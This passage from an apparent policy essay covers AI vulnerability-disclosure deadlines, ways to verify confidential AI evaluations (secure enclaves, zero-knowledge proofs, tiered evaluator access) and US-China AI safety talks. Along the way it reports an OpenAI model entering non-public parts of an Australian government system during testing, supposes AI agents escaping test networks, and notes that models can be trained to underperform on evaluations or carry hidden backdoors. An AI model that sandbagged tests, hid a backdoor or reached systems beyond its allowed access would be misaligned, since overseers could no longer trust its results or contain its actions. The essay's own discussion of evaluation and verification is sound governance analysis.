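Maintainers had fixed about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The true share may be higher because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts any repair that follows a report, even if the maintainers would have made it anyway. A repair also protects only the users who install it.

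In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck drew a much harsher conclusion, counting 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings and calling the result a staggering failure. The trade press repeated the figure, for example in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed on the public list, which is less complete than Anthropic's overall count. Most of the 37,966 are possible flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported to anyone, so nobody could be expected to have fixed them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, found that some of the criticism was sound and some misread Anthropic's numbers.

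VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and suggested that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be right, but Anthropic told the maintainers first so that they could fix flaws before criminals used them, and the number would also be low if this worked.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and thought it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. His objections concern the evidence, but the choice of partners deserves scrutiny too. One company decided whose software would be checked first, and it planned to expand the programme together with "US and allied governments". A hospital in Kenya benefits if it uses Firefox or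 an open-source program that Anthropic has searched. But it gets no benefit for a booking system made by a local firm outside the programme, and it will be more exposed when criminals obtain a model of similar ability.

### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

For years the usual disclosure deadline in software security was 90 days. In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic, which both send many vulnerability reports, announced that they would shorten it. The table shows Project Zero's change as Silvanovich describes it, and Anthropic's as set out in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026).

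| | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days for the repair, then 30 for users to install it | 90 days in total, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days, with technical details 45 days after a repair | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with technical details 30 days after a repair |

Both give the same main reason. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime, and AI has made that assumption unsafe. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck's count of duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from two in early September to more than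 1,600 two months later. VulnCheck interprets this as a sign that others are finding the same flaws, although Anthropic's own models may have found some of them twice.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that some attacker finds a given flaw. Over three months the chance is about 6%, which may be an acceptable risk if it allows a careful repair. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over three months rises to 49%. Shortening the disclosure deadline to one month therefore reduces the risk a lot if it makes the maintainers finish sooner. If they still need three months, publishing after one reveals an unrepaired flaw to every attacker when probably none of them had found it.

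When Project Zero consulted the companies that receive its reports, they raised this danger. They also feared that their staff would rush to fix flaws that had a deadline and neglect worse ones that didn't, and that companies unable to meet a very short deadline might stop trying. Project Zero decided to shorten its deadline in stages to give companies time to improve.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to wait before publishing details once a repair is out. Project Zero has dropped its waiting period because attackers can now use AI to study a repair and work out the flaw almost immediately. Silvanovich argues that withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits 30 days so that users can install the repair, though it may publish sooner if the details are already known or would help defenders stop an attack. Waiting makes sense if many attackers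 lack the skill or the models to work backwards from a repair. That group is shrinking as good models become free to download, so the case for waiting will probably weaken.

Some repairs can't meet any of these deadlines. Hospitals, power stations and other critical services may need months to install new software safely, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for such cases. Project Zero has occasionally made exceptions too, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. A flaw in an AI model seems to deserve similar treatment if repairing it takes new training.

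### When reports arrive faster than repairs

A deadline can make a slow organisation hurry, but it doesn't help one that has too few staff to make the repairs. Suppose the volunteers who maintain the hospital booking program can repair 10 flaws a month, and AI companies start to send them 40 a month, which is 30 more than they can repair. Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 would make the first unrepaired flaws public after one month instead of three, but about 30 unrepaired flaws a month would still eventually become public.

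Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but that several maintainers were badly overstretched and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. In November it admitted that it still hadn't published some serious flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate, but maintainers will pay less attention to a deadline if they expect the finder to extend it.

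Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before it sends a large number of reports. If it sent the volunteers only 10 a month, they could meet every deadline. But the other 30 flaws would stay on Anthropic's list with no deadline, because a deadline starts only when somebody reports the flaw. In early November, Anthropic had almost 33,000 possible flaws it hadn't reported. Many of these may be mistakes or duplicates, but outside security firms had confirmed as many as 4,100 of them. Anyone with a similar model might find the same flaws, and the people who run the affected programs don't know they need protection.

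Organisations that repair their own code cope better with disclosure deadlines. Mozilla made 271 repairs, and Anthropic reports that business customers used a publicly available Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic partly attributes the difference to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The deadlines are therefore more reasonable for large companies than for the volunteers whose programs those companies often use.

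Checking reports also takes time. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic launched a free service, OSS Scanner, for open-source projects that are willing to do some of the checking themselves. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the service sends these projects reports that no human has reviewed. Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to these reports.

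Early results from one project aren't encouraging. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from the service. They decided that 19 weren't security flaws, confirmed six as minor and hadn't yet judged the other nine. The security firms that Anthropic pays had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a flaw as real even if the maintainers see no need to fix it. Other projects may get better reports, but reviewing these took time that curl's maintainers could have spent on repairs.

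## How can outsiders trust a result whose details are withheld?

Suppose an institute announces that a new model broke into its test network in four of ten attempts, but withholds the machines, prompts and transcripts because they would help attackers. Nobody else can repeat the test, so anyone who accepts the result has to trust that the institute tested the model customers use, counted every attempt and tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability.

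The publisher may also gain from a misleading number. A company selling a model benefits if the model looks safe, and a company that wants to seem ahead of its rivals may benefit if its model looks dangerous. A government institute may want to protect a national company or its own budget.

A publisher can mislead people without lying by releasing only its best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best scorer. If all 27 had been equally good, and their scores had varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would still have scored about 6 points above the average. A company could pick the safest-looking of several results in the same way.

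More openness would help, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can't create well-founded trust by itself, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The table compares four ways to check a result without publishing everything.

| Remedy | What it reveals | Whom outsiders still have to trust | Use so far |
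|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator with privileged access | Confidential details, to the evaluator only | The evaluator | Common, but usually with limited access |
| Yes-or-no attestation | One answer | The company | Occasional |
| Private test in a secure environment | The result, to whoever the two sides agree on | The chip maker, the cloud company and whoever checked the software | A few trials |
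| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model gave a particular answer | Whoever checked the proof system | Research, mostly on small models |

### What an evaluator can conclude

An evaluator's conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. The table shows what an evaluator can conclude at each of the three access levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026).

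| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read the answers and written reasoning, with safeguards on or off | Brief statements about its own tests, and how its safeguards perform | Whether the model has obvious dangers |
| 2 | Also retrain the model on chosen examples and see how likely it was to give each answer | Also a detailed description of its test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards hold |
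| 3 | Also examine and alter the model's internal calculations | Also full test reports and transcripts | The most accurate estimate, and whether the company's own results are right |

Suppose a model gives the correct short answer to a dangerous question 2% of the time. An evaluator at level 1 who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing that answer, and may conclude that the model can't produce it. At level 2, the evaluator can see the 2% probability directly. This matters because an attacker can ask hundreds of times.

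More information can't always make up for less access to the model. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Backdoors are very hard to find by asking the model questions, even with all the training data.

The paper recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days for the first two levels and longer for the third. Evaluators have often had a week or less. Companies have provided parts of level 2 at various times, and the paper considers it feasible for them to provide all of it. It found no case of outside evaluators trying level 3 on a closed model, but it relied on public records, and some arrangements may be private.

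An evaluator can publish how much access it had to the model without revealing anything sensitive. Readers need to know this because a finding of no dangerous ability is much weaker evidence after a week of asking the model questions than after a month of retraining it.

Outsiders also need to know whether the evaluator is independent. A company that pays for an evaluation, or can refuse access next time, has some influence over the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a redacted version.

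Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, which describe how far an audit relies on the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. An audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

### Asking the company for one answer

A company that won't show an evaluator its internal results may still answer a yes-or-no question about them. *Expanding External Access* reports that OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Such a statement, called an attestation, is easy for the company to give and may prevent a serious mistake, since an evaluator with limited access could miss a danger the company has already found.

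METR had to take OpenAI's word for it, however. A company could also truthfully say that nothing contradicted the evaluator's findings if it had never run a comparable test. It would be more useful to ask whether the company tested the model without safeguards, retrained it to bring out dangerous abilities, and reported every run. A false answer would be easier to expose later than a vague assurance, especially if a regulator can demand the evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar approach in California's SB 53, under which companies disclose evidence about their safety practices and government bodies can check their claims.

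### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Evaluators want to protect their questions, just as developers usually want to protect their models' weights, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A developer that runs the test on its own servers can read the questions and may later train on them, even by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that the developer could also train the model to do badly on those particular tasks. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne found that existing methods for outside evaluation rarely protect the evaluator.

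A secure enclave can protect both the developer and the evaluator. It is a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip can also produce a fingerprint of the software it is running, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs this fingerprint with a secret key derived from numbers the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides can therefore check what the enclave will do with their files before sending them.

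Trask and colleagues describe a test of this kind in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check that it is running the software they expect.
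4. If their programs have to work closely together, they can first exchange mock versions to practise with.
5. Both upload their real files to the enclave.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with any trade secrets blacked out. Software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding numbers, and that none of these can send data out. Both then approve the test.
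7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed.

In 2026 Google and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model with private weights. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the unused reserve of a benchmark called AILuminate and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves. Singapore's institute tested the same model with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

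*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an earlier trial that used public material in place of secrets. Anthropic, AISI and the non-profit OpenMined ran GPT-2 on a public set of biology questions in an enclave. The evaluation took less than two hours once the files were in place. However, Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, so the trial hid less than the later method is meant to.

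The 2026 trial was an advance, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. The method should be secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to cheat, the chip's secret numbers leak or someone finds a flaw in the software. But Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and its services signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. Step 6 was also incomplete because Gemini's code relied on proprietary components that the team found too difficult to replace, so AVERI couldn't have all of the code inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Renting the machine from a different cloud company would reduce the first problem, but someone would still have to rewrite the code to fix the second.

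The trial used a small model on a single advanced chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. The researchers come from the organisations that took part, and their paper doesn't give the model's scores, so an independent replication would be valuable.

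Even in a perfect enclave, a test's scores can gradually reveal its contents. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) describes this problem for secure tests in general. A developer could submit two versions of a model that differ only in how they answer questions about one poison. If their scores differ, the test must contain such a question. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of runs, rounding the scores or withholding the exact scores.

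### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof would let outsiders check a result without trusting a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that a model with those weights gave a certain answer to a question but reveals nothing else about the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses such proofs to show that a private model reached a stated benchmark score, although its system reveals the general type of model.

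Customers could check later answers against the same commitment, which would expose a company that had one version tested and sold another. An enclave test alone can't do this. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest the simpler safeguard of giving each version an arbitrary identification number. The numbers would make results easier to compare, but somebody would still have to confirm that the company uses them honestly.

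The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model, though checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. At that rate, proving one run for each of 6,000 questions would take 27 days. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured average proving times of 104 to 526 seconds for three versions of the much older GPT-2, with inputs of only 16 tokens. Researchers are also working on proofs of how a developer trained a model, but the timings in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) come from synthetic data and separate measurements of each operation, not from training a real model.

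Proofs take less computation if they cover only a random sample of the calculation. Suppose a company fakes 10% of the work and the proof covers 50 randomly chosen pieces. The chance that all 50 are genuine is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the company will almost certainly be caught. If it fakes only 1%, it has a 61% chance of escaping detection.

Sampling works well for exposing a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, which is the main purpose of the system that *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes. It is much less suitable for a safety test, because under the system's default settings a company could replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much work, and replacing a tenth of an answer could still turn harmful instructions into a refusal.

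Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true in principle, but proving a full safety test of a leading model is still too slow to be practical. These proofs also don't hide the test questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them.

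### Verification between the United States and China

Governments that distrust each other have the most use for such methods. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks. Their co-authors include Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the study of nuclear locks, and they draw on lessons from past cooperation.

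Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. "Companies should release only safe models" is too vague. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise example, that countries allow wide release of powerful models only after evaluating the risks to international security and judging them manageable. An inspector could at least check whether the evaluation took place before the release.

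The study groups the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. Audits seem to belong to the first group, zero-knowledge proofs to the second and secure enclaves to the third. The study finds that some methods are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

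The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more optimistic assessment. It concludes that countries could verify compliance with many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both assessments may be right, since a method can work technically before either government is willing to rely on it.

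### Why verification is easier for rivals than testing

In assessing which safety work rivals could share, Bucknall and colleagues judged verification less risky than joint evaluations because it mostly confirms claims one side has already made. A test of dangerous capabilities is meant to discover something new, which might help a rival, but a method for checking how much computing power a company used for training probably wouldn't help anyone build a stronger model.

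One example is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft carried certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect them before the flight, so each country knew in advance roughly what the other could see. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements through their Joint Verification Experiment, which helped arms control progress.

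Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors may learn how a site's security works, and a country could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool so that it can break an agreement and still pass the checks. Bucknall and colleagues call such a flaw a "verification backdoor". Suppose the tool compares the fingerprint of a tested model with that of the model in use, but a saboteur has made it ignore half of each fingerprint. The saboteur's country might then be able to switch models without detection. If the other country stopped looking for other evidence because it trusted the checks, it would be worse off than with no tool.

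Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. Trask and colleagues would also let anyone rebuild an enclave's software from its public source code and compare fingerprints. One honest person could then expose a secretly altered copy, but rebuilding wouldn't expose a flaw in the public code itself, so experts from both countries would still need to study that code.

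Neither approach covers the chips, whose lowest-level software is secret. Intel and AMD, whose chips support these enclaves, are American, so Chinese officials may worry that the chip maker and an American cloud company could work together against them. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American devices for securing nuclear weapons. Cryptographic proofs would suit rivals better because they don't depend on anyone's chips, but they are the furthest from practical use.

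Verification could show that a company ran the test it described, but a weak test would still miss the danger. The United States and China may therefore need to discuss testing methods, even though other work is easier and less risky to share. The Carnegie Endowment considers shared approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities one of the most valuable possible results of contact between the two countries.

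### What a country without testers can check

Officials in a country with no testing institute can still check how much access an evaluator had, who paid for the work and which version of the model it covered. They can also compare findings from evaluators with different interests. If AISI and Concordia AI reached the same conclusion about a Chinese model, it would be hard to see why both would mislead people in the same direction, though they might have made the same mistake. Once zero-knowledge proofs are practical, officials could check one in seconds on an ordinary computer.

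Secure enclaves would let such a country do more, because the people who write a test wouldn't need to hold the model. In the third joint test, Kenya's staff wrote tasks about local risks and Singapore ran them. With an enclave, Kenya could keep its Kiswahili questions private, test a closed model and read the answers itself, much as Singapore did with Gemini. Kenya would need the developer's consent, money for the machine and someone to review the code. Under Trask and colleagues' proposal, participants could have an auditor they trust rebuild the software for them.

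An international body could provide that expertise for many countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits of powerful models and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a smaller step, with countries that already have safety institutes jointly building the technical capacity for verification. It also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

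Governments would probably accept a body that only checks and reports more readily than one that can stop a company's work. The reporting body's inspectors could confirm that an evaluator ran a named test on an identified version of a model, then publish the result and how much access the evaluator had. If the inspectors used secure enclaves, the body wouldn't need to store model weights or a large collection of dangerous test questions, either of which would attract thieves. Inspectors from rival countries could work in pairs, since each would have a reason to report the other's omissions.

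The present network of institutes couldn't easily take on this role, because China isn't a member and developers outside its members' jurisdiction could refuse access. A country without experts might also overestimate what the body's approval means. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's warning that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. Each report would therefore have to state which dangers the inspectors hadn't checked, in terms a minister with no technical staff could understand.

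## When do safety results become bargaining chips?

The holder of a secret safety result may offer it only in exchange for something else, such as lower tariffs or access to computer chips. Negotiators call this issue linkage, making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. Methods for checking the result are of little use to a country that can't get it.

A safety result works as a bargaining chip only if other countries want it, its holder can keep it from them, and they believe the holder would do so. Published test software can't be used this way because anyone can download it. Elicitation methods, private incident reports and access to unreleased models are much easier to withhold, and many governments want them. But a threat to withhold safety information is often hard to believe, because the holder usually benefits when others use it.

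### When a threat to withhold is empty

Suppose a country has found a better way to keep AI agents inside a test network, and the technique would be worth 5 to its rival. The holder would also be safer if the rival used it, since an escaped agent could attack computers in either country. That extra safety is worth 3 to the holder. But the rival would also save time on safety work and catch up a little, a loss of 1 for the holder.

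The holder therefore gains 2 by giving the technique away. It can announce that it won't share unless the rival cuts its tariffs, but the rival can refuse and wait, because the holder still does better by sharing. If the holder instead loses 4 by giving up its lead, sharing for nothing leaves it 1 worse off, so the threat is credible.

| | Lost lead costs 1 | Lost lead costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's result if it shares for nothing | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
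| What the holder does if the rival offers nothing | Shares | Withholds |
| Payment that leaves both better off | None needed | Between 1 and 5 |

In practice, the rival has to guess how much losing the lead would hurt the holder. Suppose the technique is worth 5 to the rival, and the holder asks for a concession that would set the rival back 2. If the rival agrees, it gains 3. If it refuses, it gains 5 if the holder is bluffing and nothing if the threat is real. Refusing is therefore better on average if the rival thinks the chance of a real threat is below 40%.

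A holder of a safety technique that wants a concession for sharing it has a reason to exaggerate how much the technique would help a rival. It could call an ordinary containment design a sensitive military secret, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from honest caution. Such claims are harder to make if safety institutes have already used published criteria to decide which details are dangerous.

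A holder might also withhold a technique it would gain from sharing, so that the rival takes its later threats seriously. It would give up 2 now, but if the rival then paid 1 for each of the next five techniques, the holder would end up 3 ahead. The rival can see this too, and may refuse to pay because it doesn't want to set a precedent. While they wait for each other to give in, the rival's agents are no better contained.

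The country that needs a safeguard also has some leverage. If the safeguard costs that country 6 to install and is worth only 5 to it, the country won't install it at its own expense. A rival that holds the safeguard and would gain 2 from the country's safety could sensibly contribute between 1 and 2. But a country that expects such payments may claim that every safeguard is too expensive, or neglect safety until someone else offers to pay.

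### Indonesia's flu samples

Indonesia made a credible threat to withhold virus samples in 2007, when it stopped sharing samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The virus killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a network in which national laboratories send flu samples, free of charge, to a few specialised laboratories, which study how the viruses are changing and pass suitable strains to vaccine makers. In the mid-2000s the specialised laboratories particularly wanted samples of H5N1.

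Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected after an Australian company developed an experimental vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In a pandemic, wealthy countries would probably have bought most of the supply, leaving Indonesians to wait for a vaccine developed from their own patients' samples. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia almost entirely stopped sending samples and demanded better access to vaccines.

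Only Indonesia could supply foreign laboratories with viruses from its patients, and it expected so little from the vaccines that it seemed to have little to lose by withholding the viruses. But the refusal was dangerous because experts abroad could no longer closely follow whether the virus was becoming better at spreading between people. If it had, Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer.

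WHO's members negotiated for four years. During the talks, a different flu virus caused the 2009 pandemic, and wealthy countries had already reserved much of the early vaccine. In May 2011 the members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, agreeing to share viruses and benefits "on an equal footing". Laboratories in the network still exchange samples free of charge. A vaccine maker that wants samples signs a contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, or reserving 10% at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, and the original estimate put their half at about $28 million a year.

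Indonesia's refusal thus led to a standing rule that could also benefit other poor countries. The exchange covered only viruses and vaccines, so a dispute about tariffs wouldn't automatically end it. But no flu pandemic tested the vaccine commitments in the framework's first decade, and WHO's members still disagreed about terms for other diseases. When they adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, they left the exchange of samples for benefits to a later annex.

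A similar rule would give any institute that supplied tasks or incident records the right to run the finished test on the same models. This could help countries such as Kenya, which wrote tasks for the third joint test but didn't run them.

However, Kenya would have less leverage than Indonesia did, because developers can hire other Kiswahili speakers to write tasks and usually have their own logs of an incident. Countries with virus samples are also losing leverage, because laboratories can now rebuild a flu virus from its published genetic sequence, while the framework's contracts cover physical samples.

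### The United States and China since 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official engagement on AI safety nevertheless stopped for two years, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*.

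Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed alerts for AI incidents that affect national security.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US made the proposal at a meeting of trade negotiators in an office borrowed from the bank JPMorgan. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Beijing has pressed for changes to those controls more consistently than for anything else. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published by China's official news agency, Xinhua, gives AI one sentence and leaves out the American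 proposal.

Xi arrived in Washington that week for a state visit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh item creates an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. Other items include an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta.

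The White House announced the same dialogue under another name. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. The Chinese list still uses "AI". The difference in wording is harmless in itself, but officials who describe their agreement differently may also disagree about what it requires.

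On 10 November Bessent gave the clearest public sign so far that the talks might cover testing. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China has not taken part in any of the safety institutes' joint tests, so even a modest exchange would be new.

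Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions didn't stop Xi from supporting further contact on AI safety. He and Trump still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

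The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, an agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention that agreement, or the new dialogue and incident channel. In late November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

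The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably also have to settle the future of their tariff truce there, so AI safety will once again share the agenda with trade.

### What would trigger an alert?

Neither the U.S. nor China has publicly explained which incidents the new channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) pointed this out in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the alert threshold was still undefined. The governments also hadn't announced who would staff the channel, what should happen after an alert, or a date for the exchange due that month.

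An incident in Australia shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of a government service that reports Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. American officials could reasonably conclude that this didn't affect China's national security. But Chinese officials might want to know that an American model had entered a foreign government's system, because the same could happen to one of theirs. Australia isn't part of the channel.

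A clearer case would be an American test agent that escapes and starts to probe a Chinese power company's network. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other. To prevent that mistake, an alert would have to arrive quickly and include the time of the escape, the computers the agent was using and a way to block it.

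Washington would have a strong reason to send this alert, since China might otherwise retaliate, so it couldn't plausibly threaten to withhold such warnings until China made trade concessions. A government has less reason to warn a victim that hasn't noticed anything, as happened with some of Anthropic's intrusions, because it could stay quiet to avoid embarrassment. The channel will probably be most reliable for accidents that the other country would have discovered anyway.

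An alert could also be false. A government that had deliberately attacked a power company could blame a runaway AI agent, and the other side would need some way to verify that claim. Officials who have used the channel only once or twice will have little basis for judging whether to believe the alert.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. A low threshold for alerting each other would give officials more practice, though each alert might also reveal a weakness in a company's security. To avoid this, the two governments could begin with the accidents of summer 2026, most of which are already public, and compare which ones they would have wanted to hear about. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly thinks cooperation could begin with limited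 technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

### The case for keeping safety apart from trade

Thorbecke, a newspaper columnist, argued before the September summit that governments should keep AI safety separate from the rest of their economic contest, with neither side offering chips or a tariff truce in return for promises about AI risks. In Thorbecke's view, the talks would succeed if each government could see what the other feared and what it was doing about it. Thorbecke quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects that if leaders can't see this, they will assume the other side is ignoring safety in order to win.

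The containment technique example supports this view whenever the holder would gain from sharing the technique without getting anything in return. Suppose the holder makes it part of a trade deal anyway, and the deal has a 30% chance of collapsing within a year. If the deal collapses and the holder carries out its threat to withhold the technique, the holder loses the 2 it would have gained from sharing, and the rival loses 5. Both sides will have put useful safety work at risk for the sake of tariffs.

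In August 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military contacts with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The visit had nothing to do with climate change, but suspending the talks let China show its anger with little immediate harm to itself.

The same thing could happen to the AI dialogue. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson calls the AI talks "integral" to the relationship Beijing wants with Washington. That gives China a reason to continue them while relations are good, but also suggests the talks may suffer if relations worsen. In Shenzhen, Xi brought up Taiwan in the same meeting as AI.

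Unofficial talks are harder to use as bargaining chips. Thorbecke counts a dozen discussions since 2023 between Chinese and Western experts, including some officials who attended in a private capacity. The participants can't grant tariff cuts or chip licences, so nobody gains much by demanding them. The participants also can't commit a government to anything, which limits how much these talks can replace official ones.

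### What each government fears

Chinese commentators worry that safety talks will become another way to hold their country back. Thorbecke cites one such warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Washington has already used national security to justify export controls and blacklists, so Chinese officials have some reason to expect it to use safety the same way. In July, Xi supported human control of AI but objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

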